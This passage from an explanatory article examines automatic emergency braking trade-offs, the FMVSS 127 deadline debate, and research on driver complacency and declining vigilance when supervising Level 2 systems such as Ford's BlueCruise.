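or about one in six. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly changes this. To get down to one false stop for every ten correct ones, the software would have to flag only about one harmless object in 50,000.

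A second sensor can reduce false alarms, but it can also stop the car from braking for a real stopped vehicle. In the table, a camera has to confirm each alarm from the first detector before the car brakes. The lenient setting confirms 90% of real stopped cars and 1% of harmless objects, and the strict setting confirms 70% and 0.1%. The table's numbers are scaled up to 100 stopped cars and 500,000 harmless objects.

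| Setting | Stopped cars the car brakes for | False stops | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| With lenient camera check | 89 | 5 | 95% |
| With strict camera check | 69 | 0.5 | 99% |

The lenient check removes 99% of the false stops, but the car then misses 11 in 100 stopped cars, up from one. With the strict check, the car makes almost no false stops but misses 31 in 100 stopped cars. The calculation assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently.

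How strict the check should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the harm from a false stop, M the harm from hitting a stopped car, and q the chance that the driver fails to brake in time. If braking would prevent the crash, it does more good than harm when the probability p of a real obstacle satisfies

p > F / (F + qM)

Suppose that hitting a stopped car is 20 times as harmful as braking for no reason, and let q be the chance that the driver would miss the hazard. If nobody is watching the road, q is 1 and the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above about 5%. If the driver would catch 99 out of 100 such hazards, q is 0.01 and the threshold rises to about 83%. At a probability of 17%, the car should therefore brake if the driver is inattentive and leave the braking to the driver if they are attentive.

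Ford's argument about false alarms is much stronger if the driver is watching and ready to respond to obstacles the system ignores. A high threshold for braking becomes dangerous when the driver has stopped looking. A car could in principle lower its threshold when its driver camera detected the driver looking away, though this would cause more false stops.

The carmaker may also weigh missed vehicles and false stops differently from the public. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for avoiding a stopped car that the system misses, but a false stop is plainly the car's fault and will annoy many more customers.

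### Test speeds and highway speeds

Nearly every new car in the United States has automatic emergency braking, but for years the usual test of it was very easy. Twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, in 2016 to make it standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a car met the performance requirement if it slowed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, even if it still crashed.

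Stopping distance rises with the square of speed. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph, but nine times that from 75 mph. At 25 mph, the system can therefore wait to brake until the obstacle is close enough to be unmistakable, but on a highway it can't wait that long.

In 2024, IIHS replaced this test with a higher-speed one that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. It notes that many current models do far better than the pledge required. Even the older systems were worth having. AAA (2024), the American motoring organisation, cites NHTSA studies in which emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by up to 49%. That figure covers rear-end crashes in general, so it doesn't show how well a car will handle a stationary vehicle at 75 mph.

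The US government has since set a much harder target. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will make emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and brake for an imminent collision at speeds up to 90 mph.

| Test or limit | Speed | What the car must do | Distance to stop at 8 m/s² |
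|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 pledge | 12 and 25 mph | Lose 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | 2 m and 8 m |
| FMVSS 127, avoidance | Up to 62 mph | Avoid contact | 48 m |
| BlueCruise, hands-free | Up to 80 mph | No test; this is Ford's speed limit | 80 m |
| FMVSS 127, activation | Up to 90 mph | Apply the brakes | 101 m |

The 62 mph figure may overstate what the standard requires. Under the rule NHTSA proposed in 2023, a car had to avoid contact by itself only up to 50 mph, as Axios' *U.S. to require high-speed crash-avoidance tech on new cars* (2023) reported. The 62 mph limit applied when the driver was braking, but not hard enough. Harris and colleagues give the 62 mph figure without separating the two cases. If the final tests keep this distinction, the requirement stops at 50 mph when the driver has not noticed a stalled car and so does not brake.

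Between 62 and 90 mph, the car has to brake but may still crash. Even then, braking helps: one second at 8 m/s² slows a car from 75 mph to about 57 and removes some 42% of its kinetic energy. The NTSB judged that both BlueCruise crashes were probably beyond what the Mach-E's systems could handle, but noted that the new standard covers such situations.

### A deadline that may move to 2031

Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule that November, but kept this deadline and gave small manufacturers until September 2030.

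The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, has opposed the standard from the start. It asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in 2024 and challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard. According to a Reuters report published on the French site Boursorama, the alliance calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. The alliance's president also said that without substantial changes, the standard would make cars brake erratically and confuse drivers.

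In November 2026, the government partly agreed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, despite its title. The proposal would move the main deadline to September 2031 and the small manufacturers' deadline to September 2032. It would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and set out how to check that a system can detect its own malfunctions. The 62 and 90 mph limits would stay for now, but NHTSA asked for comments and data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking. In early December, IIHS still gave 2029 as the date in the current regulation.

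NHTSA's main reason for the delay was that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Land Line also quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reproduces a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, which called the delay unnecessary. The group found the delay odd because the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The group has a point, though a driverless taxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car.

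Delay also puts people at risk. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year once in force. Those benefits would build up gradually as new cars replaced old ones, so the deaths caused by a two-year delay can't be calculated by simply doubling 360. But the effects would last, because cars sold in 2030 without the better systems would still be on the road well into the 2040s.

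### Newer cars and newer sensors

The best recent evidence on highway speeds comes from the same announcement, in which NHTSA reported that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA published no speeds or failure rates with this finding, so it is unclear how far the cars fell short. Still, the result supports Ford's claim that other companies' cars have the same weakness.

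In May 2026, the 2026 Tesla Model Y became the first model to pass a new set of driver-assistance tests in NHTSA's consumer rating programme, according to FenderBender's *2026 Tesla Y is First Vehicle to Pass new NHTSA ADAS Benchmark*. The result applies to cars built from 12 November 2025. They passed four new tests, including automatic braking for pedestrians, and four older ones, including forward collision warning and braking for an imminent crash. The tests are pass-or-fail and run under set conditions. A pass shows that the car can brake for a target on a track, but it is little evidence that a car travelling at 75 mph at night would brake for a stalled car that appears from behind a truck.

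Track tests are also poor at catching false stops. At the invented rate of one false alarm per 50,000 harmless objects, a car that passed ten such objects per kilometre would brake unnecessarily about once every 5,000 km. A few dozen test runs would almost certainly miss this. A carmaker could therefore pass the test by lowering the confidence threshold, and customers would later experience the false stops on the road.

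Lidar should help with both kinds of error, because it measures direction much more finely than radar and does not need daylight. Lidar beams a tenth of a degree apart are about 26 centimetres apart at 150 metres. Several would hit the back of a stalled car, and the software could tell from their height that the object was on the road and not an overpass above it. Rain, fog and dark, poorly reflecting surfaces can still weaken the signal. NHTSA's announcement does not separate cars with lidar from cars without it, so it does not show how much lidar would improve braking for stationary vehicles at 70 mph.

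## How smooth operation leads drivers to rely on the car too much

Drivers cannot see which objects the car's software has recognised, so most judge a Level 2 system by how it drives, and on most days it drives well. After a few months, a driver has had hundreds of good trips and may never have seen the car approach a stalled vehicle, so checking on it a little less often feels like common sense.

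Psychologists call it automation complacency when a driver checks the system less than its actual reliability warrants. Overreliance is a broader term that covers using automation without proper monitoring and using it in situations it was not designed for. The NTSB found that the driver in the San Antonio crash had relied too much on BlueCruise, and that the Philadelphia driver probably had too.

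Complacency depends on a comparison with real reliability, which the driver doesn't know and can hardly learn from experience.

### What 300 good trips can prove

Let p be the chance that the automation fails on a given trip in a way the driver has to catch. If trips are independent, the chance of n trips in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the driver can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

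(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the boundary is close to

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a driver who has made 300 trips without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100 trips. Someone who commutes by car twice a day, 250 days a year, needs about seven months to collect even that much evidence.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trips all go well | Clean trips needed to rule this rate out | Time needed at 500 trips a year |
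|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trips | 5% | 300 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 | 60 years |

A system that failed once in 1,000 trips would fail about every two years for each driver, which is far too often for a driver who has stopped watching. Yet three in four drivers would complete their first 300 trips without experiencing a failure.

The carmaker sees many failures even when most drivers see none. If a million people each make 500 trips a year and the system fails once in 10,000 trips, there will be 50,000 failures a year. About 95% of the drivers will not experience any of them, and will honestly tell a friend that the car has never failed.

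### Trips that taught the driver nothing

Even the rule of three sets too low a limit on the failure rate, because it treats every trip as a test. A trip with no stopped vehicle in the lane provides no evidence of how the car responds to one. If only three of the 300 trips included such a vehicle, and the car braked for all three, the driver can rule out only failure rates above 63% for that hazard. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut does not work with so few cases.) The trips are also much alike, so a driver who commutes by day gets no evidence about how the car drives at night.

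Careful drivers learn even less about what the car will do, because a driver who brakes as soon as brake lights appear ahead never finds out whether the car would have braked. To find out, the driver would have to wait, and since the car usually does brake, drivers who wait mostly come to believe that waiting is safe.

The hands-free message on a Ford's instrument panel can add to this confidence. Hands-free mode requires a type of road approved on the map, but none of its conditions concerns whether the lane is clear. The system can stay in this mode while the car approaches a stalled vehicle that it has not recognised. Yet a driver could easily take permission to let go of the wheel as a sign that the car can handle whatever is on the road ahead.

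### Steady automation and missed failures

The first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures came from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people do four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any that the routine missed.

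The researchers varied the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected). In some conditions reliability stayed low or stayed high, and in others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at detecting the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated.

This suggests that consistent performance itself encourages people to stop checking. When a system is sometimes plainly unreliable, its user has a reason to keep watching it. A Level 2 car on a familiar highway is much more like the constant condition, since it behaves the same way from day to day.

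When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This offers only limited reassurance about Level 2, where the car steers and the driver only has to watch, because drivers also do other things, such as using a phone or eating breakfast, and attention can also fade during long periods of watching. The experiment used half-hour sessions with repeated malfunctions, so it is a better guide to why people stop checking than to how often a driver would miss a failure that occurs once in several years.

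### Why a better system can leave a less aware driver

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, has argued that as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the person overseeing it becomes less likely to know what is going on and less able to take over when it fails. She calls this the automation conundrum. It develops an idea that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

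Endsley bases her argument on her concept of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University thesis on warning drivers through vibration, summarises Endsley's reasons why drivers lose this awareness under automation. They monitor poorly and rely on the system too much, they have limited information about the system or the road, and they are less mentally engaged because they are no longer driving. Mukherjee and colleagues quote Endsley's description of the driver's change "from being an active controller of the vehicle to a passive monitor".

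The loss of engagement matters because it affects even drivers who do not trust the car. A sceptical driver who watches constantly still does not make the small steering and speed corrections that would otherwise keep the driver aware of the state of the road.

If the automation fails on a share f of trips and the driver misses a share m of those failures, nobody catches the failure on a share f × m of trips. The invented figures below illustrate when the conundrum becomes a problem.

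| Automation fails | Driver misses | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 100 | 5% | 1 trip in 2,000 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 50% | 1 trip in 2,000 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 100% | 1 trip in 10,000 |

If a system becomes ten times more reliable but its driver becomes ten times more likely to miss a failure, missed failures are as frequent as before. But a driver can't miss more than every failure, so if the automation keeps improving, it eventually becomes safer even with nobody watching. Endsley's claim is therefore a warning about systems that are good enough for drivers to stop checking but still fail too often for that to be safe, not an argument against better automation in general. A car that handles ordinary traffic very well but may not brake for a stalled vehicle at 75 mph fits that description.

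### Looking away, and looking without acting

Drivers can rely too much on the automation even while watching the road. One driver might miss a stalled car ahead because they are reading a message, while another sees it in time to brake but waits for the automation to do so. Looking up would help only the first driver, because the second has already seen the stalled car.

Hands-free driving seems to draw drivers' eyes away from the road ahead. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites earlier research in which drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems spread their gaze more widely, looked less at the centre of the road and glanced less often at areas that matter for safety.

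The best evidence on drivers who look but still don't act comes from three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018). The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated system. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The vehicles ahead of both Mach-Es swerved in much the same way before the fatal crashes.

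The researchers used reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, the usual measures of attention. They also told drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement is partly cognitive. The driver has to see the hazard and also understand that the car cannot handle it alone. In Endsley's terms, these drivers perceived the object but wrongly projected that the car would handle it.

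With 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly lie between about 19% and 39%. The result also combines cars and garbage bags, and some people might knowingly drive over a bag. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the organisers would not let them come to harm. These are good reasons not to apply the 28% to highways, but they don't explain away the central finding, because the drivers had been told that avoiding the object was up to them.

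*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports similar evidence from a driving simulator. Drivers using automation began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when driving by hand, and had less time left before a potential collision. Most drivers dealt with hazards proactively when driving by hand. There was much weaker evidence of a difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard. That difference stood out in only one event, involving a pedestrian who did not step into the road, and the researchers warn that it may have been due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have arisen mostly between looking at a hazard and acting on it.

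A camera aimed at the driver's eyes can detect when the driver is looking at a phone. But if the driver is watching a stalled car ahead and expecting the automation to brake, the camera will register the driver as attentive.

### Four weeks with the same car

Field trials are better at measuring the first problem, drivers who turn their attention to something else, because researchers can see it on video. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Another ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with only adaptive cruise control.

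At first, the drivers handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel, about as often in automated driving as in manual driving. After a month, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, they were more than twice as likely to show these signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start.

Reagan also said that the drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) misreported this as a twelvefold rise over the month, although it quoted Reagan just below.

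A larger study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), compared three groups of drivers in the same two Volvos. The *Journal of Safety Research* published it in 2025. Group A was the ten Volvo drivers from the earlier study, so only the 19 drivers in groups B and C were new. Volvo dealers had updated the software between groups. After the first update, Pilot Assist kept steering on stretches where it had previously dropped out.

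The table shows the share of driving time on limited-access roads that drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

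At first, Groups A and B did less besides driving when using Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. In the second fortnight, they did more than three times as much with Pilot Assist on as they had in the first. This increase is consistent with drivers becoming complacent after uneventful trips. Group C was busy with other things about a third of the time from the beginning.

The pattern in groups A and B comes from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of about one hour and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7% is therefore roughly nine minutes of video, nearly all of it showing eating, grooming and similar activities. The group's use of phones and car controls with Pilot Assist fell. Group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time, or less than four minutes. One or two people eating while driving could have produced much of the change.

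Group C drove with Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. They support the claim that drivers do more non-driving activities when using automation, but they show no clear increase over the month. Reagan and colleagues had also changed the training for this group to stress the systems' benefits instead of their limits. A driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with Tesla users, describes a similar start: "When I first used the car, I was just not paying attention."

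Some drivers may trust the car from the first day because of what they have heard about it or how well it steers, so overreliance can develop without hundreds of smooth trips.

### A weekly day without automation

All these comparisons between automated and manual driving share a weakness, because drivers choose when to switch the system on and tend to do so on easy stretches of road. They may also prefer to text there, in which case automation and texting would go together even if neither caused the other.

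In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) studied thirty people who had never used a Level 2 system. Each commuted around Salt Lake City in a car with one for six to eight weeks. The researchers told the drivers not to use the system on one randomly chosen day a week, and compared that day with one of similar weather when they could use it freely. This gave the researchers two kinds of manual driving: stretches where drivers had chosen to take over, and whole commutes where they had no choice.

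Drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with manual driving on the control day, neither difference was statistically significant. Listening to the radio was the only secondary task that was more common with automation than in both kinds of manual driving, and the researchers do not consider that a serious safety concern. Drivers also used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks.

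This challenges the studies by Reagan and colleagues, who compared automated driving with manual driving that the drivers had chosen. Cooper and colleagues found a similar increase when they made the same kind of comparison, so the studies largely agree about what the cameras record but differ on how much of it the automation causes.

The increase in distraction over time also has more than one possible explanation. In Salt Lake City, drivers handled their phones more with each week of the study, whether or not automation was on. They may have been getting used to the car or forgetting the cameras. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which could explain its entire rise. The Boston drivers in group C also became more distracted when driving manually, though in groups A and B distraction increased mainly when Pilot Assist was on.

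Cooper and colleagues describe the drivers' adaptation as functional and see no sign of problematic overreliance. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their data. A study of 30 people can easily miss a moderate effect. On the control days, the averages for texting and for secondary tasks overall were between those for automation and those for chosen manual driving, as one would expect if automation caused some of the increase and the choice of easy roads caused the rest. The participants also knew that a camera was filming them.

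One of their findings does resemble complacency. Drivers who received warnings from the system got them more often as the weeks went by, and the researchers suggest that these drivers had relaxed their monitoring. But 29 of the 30 participants drove models that warned drivers when their hands put too little force on the wheel, so the increase may reflect a looser grip rather than less attention to the road.

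The study doesn't contradict the test-track result, because video coders can count yawns and text messages but can't see whether a driver looking straight ahead expects the car to brake. And drivers who text no more at Level 2 than in manual driving can still be relying on the system too much, if catching its failures takes more attention than they give it.

### What regular users believe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 604 owners in 2021 about GM's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. All three are Level 2 systems, but only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving.

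| Share of users who said they | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Texted at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| Texted at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system off | 2% | 2% | 3% |
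| Had needed to step in suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |

A majority of Super Cruise users thought texting was safe with the system on, although almost nobody in any group thought so with it off. These Super Cruise users used the system regularly, and two thirds of them had owned the car for over a year.

Good experiences alone can't explain the differences between brands. Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users reported unexpected behaviour about equally often, yet the share who were comfortable not watching the road differed by 41 percentage points. Nearly half of the Autopilot users had been forced to step in suddenly, and many of them were still comfortable.

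The design of the systems may explain this. ProPILOT Assist keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane, so the two share the work. Autopilot's lane centring switches off if the driver steers, which makes it more of a choice between steering and letting the car steer. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Among its users who were comfortable not watching, 95% felt that way in free-flowing traffic on limited-access highways and 13% on major roads with traffic lights, compared with 51% of the corresponding Autopilot users on those major roads. Super Cruise drivers may have learned from geofencing where the system is meant to be used, and many may also have concluded that it needs no supervision there.

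Mueller and colleagues caution that their survey could not separate the effect of a system from differences between the people who buy it, or tell whether hands-free driving makes a system seem more capable. Most Super Cruise owners were 55 or older, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. The interviewers also reached 90% of the Super Cruise owners by phone but only a third of the Tesla owners, and people may answer differently by phone than on a web form.

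The survey shows that misunderstanding of Level 2 is not limited to a few reckless people. Among owners who had needed to step in suddenly, 9% to 16%, depending on the system, said they had been doing something at the time that took their eyes off the road.

### Names, marketing and Ford's own research

A system's name helps shape a driver's expectations before the first trip. Mukherjee and colleagues cite legal research for the claim that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" have misled drivers about what the technology can do. They also use Dixon's term "autonowashing" for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is.

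The complaint is fair, since the name Full Self-Driving contradicts the system's need for constant supervision. It is less clear how much a name changes behaviour. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, the system with "Assist" in its name had the most cautious users, but it also differed from the others in design and customers. Volvo's Pilot Assist also has a modest name, yet group C did other tasks for a third of the time they used it.

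Better names for the system would help only drivers who misunderstand it. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom had used the automation in unsafe situations because they lacked experience or did not understand its limits, while others knowingly broke the rules.

Ford had evidence of driver misunderstanding before it launched BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, which Ford later submitted to NHTSA. For years, Ford had said partial automation was too challenging because drivers had to stay attentive, and its executives had warned of complacency.

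In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise on a highway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car veered out of its lane, the system would bring it back. Four in five missed the first flashing green light that warned them to take the wheel, though they noticed later warnings. Some drivers told Ford that they worried about becoming "too complacent or lazy behind the wheel".

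The next year, Ford tested its own system on Highway 101 in California, and 60% of drivers had the same wrong belief about the car returning to its lane. More than half failed to press the correct cruise-control button. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had acted on these findings before the launch by improving the dashboard graphics and the wording of its alerts. It said nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after one drive, and that it had since found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research. GM replied that the 2018 study does not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology.

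Companies test prototypes to find such problems, so the early results do not show that Ford sold a system it knew most drivers would misunderstand. Ford's reply is weaker on overreliance, because drivers questioned after one session have just been thinking about the system's limits and have not yet had several hundred trips on which those limits never mattered. The drivers in the test-track experiments had also received explicit instructions, but more than a quarter of them hit the object in front of them after half an hour of smooth driving.

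## Why attention falls when there is little to do

Some drivers never trust the car to brake for a stalled vehicle, and they start every trip meaning to watch the road as closely as if they were steering. After forty quiet minutes, such a driver may still miss the stalled vehicle, because the longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they detect or the more slowly they respond. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

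An overreliant driver has stopped checking because it seems unnecessary, while a driver whose vigilance has declined is still trying to check but doing it badly. Clearly explaining the car's limits might make an overreliant driver more careful, but it is little help to a driver who already believes the car has those limits.

### Mackworth's clock and Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem during the Second World War, when he found that radar operators detected less after long periods at the screen, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. He also demonstrated it with the Mackworth clock, a blank dial with a single pointer that moved round in equal steps. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. The task was easy to understand, but observers missed more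 of the double jumps as a session went on.

*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on vigilance in partly automated cars. It reports that in tasks like Mackworth's, performance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes, then stays fairly level for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults. She concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Automation therefore takes over the controlling that keeps people involved and leaves them to watch for faults, which they do badly.

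Bainbridge also explained why the obvious remedies don't fully solve the problem. An alarm can replace the operator's monitoring, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. A manager can make operators log the readings, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Her half-hour figure is best taken as a rule of thumb, since attention starts to decline much earlier and then levels off. A driver's situation also differs from a plant operator's, because the view through a windscreen changes all the time and a driver who misses something may die.

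### Why the decline happens

According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the leading explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the brain can restore it. On this view, watching for something that rarely happens is hard work, and a driver does it worse after forty minutes because the supply has run low.

McWilliams and Ward favour a nearly opposite explanation, underload. They describe an upside-down U, in which people perform best with a moderate amount to do and worse with too much or too little. A driver who only supervises has so little to do that they become less alert and disengage. But the two explanations overlap, because McWilliams and Ward also describe "passive fatigue", in which an undemanding task slowly drains the same mental resources.

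Mind-wandering is another possible explanation. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* contrasts it with the draining of resources: the driver still has attention to give, but more and more of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. *A review of visual sustained attention* describes a variant in which people gradually lose control over where their attention goes, and mind-wandering takes a growing share.

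Under each explanation, a driver could look straight ahead and still react late, so a passenger could not tell which one was right. Experiments can try to tell them apart by changing the task or the reward. If attention has drifted out of boredom, the prospect of money should bring it back, but if a mental resource has run down, only rest should restore it. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, expecting a reward lessened the decline in attention. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of depletion, though people might also have been saving some effort for when it would be rewarded. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, still find no consensus in the field.

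At least some of the attention appears to go elsewhere. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports an experiment in which 27 volunteers made two ten-minute simulated drives, one manual and one with automation, each past ten billboards showing well-known logos. Afterwards, the volunteers took a surprise test of which logos they had seen. They were more likely to have looked at a billboard, and to recognise its logo, if the automation had been on.

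The volunteers evidently had attention to spare and gave some of it to the roadside. The researchers suspect that this shift makes drivers worse at supervising the car, but they did not test whether the volunteers missed any hazards. Ten minutes is also a short time for mental resources to run out, so the result is weak evidence about what happens later in a trip.

### Seeing less or responding less

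Counting missed hazards is not enough to show that someone has become worse at detecting them. A driver who braked at every shadow would never miss a stalled car, and one who waited for complete certainty would miss many. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell hazards from harmless things, called sensitivity, from their willingness to respond. The usual measure of sensitivity is

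d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of hazards the person responds to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless things they respond to. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Suppose a driver begins a trip by catching 90% of hazards, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Sensitivity is then 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93. Half an hour later, the driver catches only 75%. Whether sensitivity has fallen depends on the false-alarm rate at that point.

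| Point in the trip | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 75% | 5% | 2.32 |
| Later, if false alarms also fall | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ has fallen, meaning the driver has become worse at telling a hazard from a harmless object. If they fall to about 1.2%, the driver can tell the two apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before responding. The car hits the same number of obstacles in both cases. Only the fall in d′ is good evidence of failing attention, because learning that hazards are rare may be enough to make people less willing to respond.

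### Forty minutes of watching for badly parked cars

The best-known experiments on vigilance in partly automated cars come from Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected a much smaller share of the hazards and reacted more slowly. Their false alarms stayed about the same, so the pattern resembled a loss of sensitivity, the second row of the table.

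The team then repeated the experiment with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, and varied how demanding the task was. The simulated car held its lane at 60 mph on a straight rural road in fog. Other cars were stopped at the intersections ahead, each visible for about a third of a second. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out about 38 centimetres into the participant's lane, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel for each of these.

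Half the participants passed a parked car every two seconds, and the rest passed one every four. In each group, the cars alternated between the left and right of the road for some participants and appeared on either side unpredictably for the others.

Rice University reported that accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, depending on the condition, though the published article gives 6% to 20%. Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Most of the drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods, well within Bainbridge's half hour.

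DeLucia suggested that drivers might be growing complacent as they got used to the car doing the driving. But the participants knew from the start that the automation could not detect these cars, so growing complacency is unlikely to explain the decline in this experiment.

This time, false alarms fell as well as hits. The researchers found that participants had become both less sensitive to hazards and less willing to respond, with the change in willingness the stronger effect. The practice drive may have contributed to that change, because one car in ten was dangerous during practice, nearly twice the share in the main drive. Participants may have started out too ready to press the button and then adjusted. The fall in accuracy therefore overstates how much worse they became at seeing the hazards.

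Participants caught fewer dangerous cars when the cars came faster or on an unpredictable side. The researchers took this as evidence that watching overloads people and drains their mental resources. But a harder task lowers scores from the first minute, which doesn't explain why scores keep falling. If resources were draining, the decline should also have been steeper in the harder conditions. On average it was, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

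Both experiments found that monitoring is unpleasant. In the larger one, participants gave high ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration, and their distress rose in all four conditions. Evidently, it takes effort to watch an automated car conscientiously.

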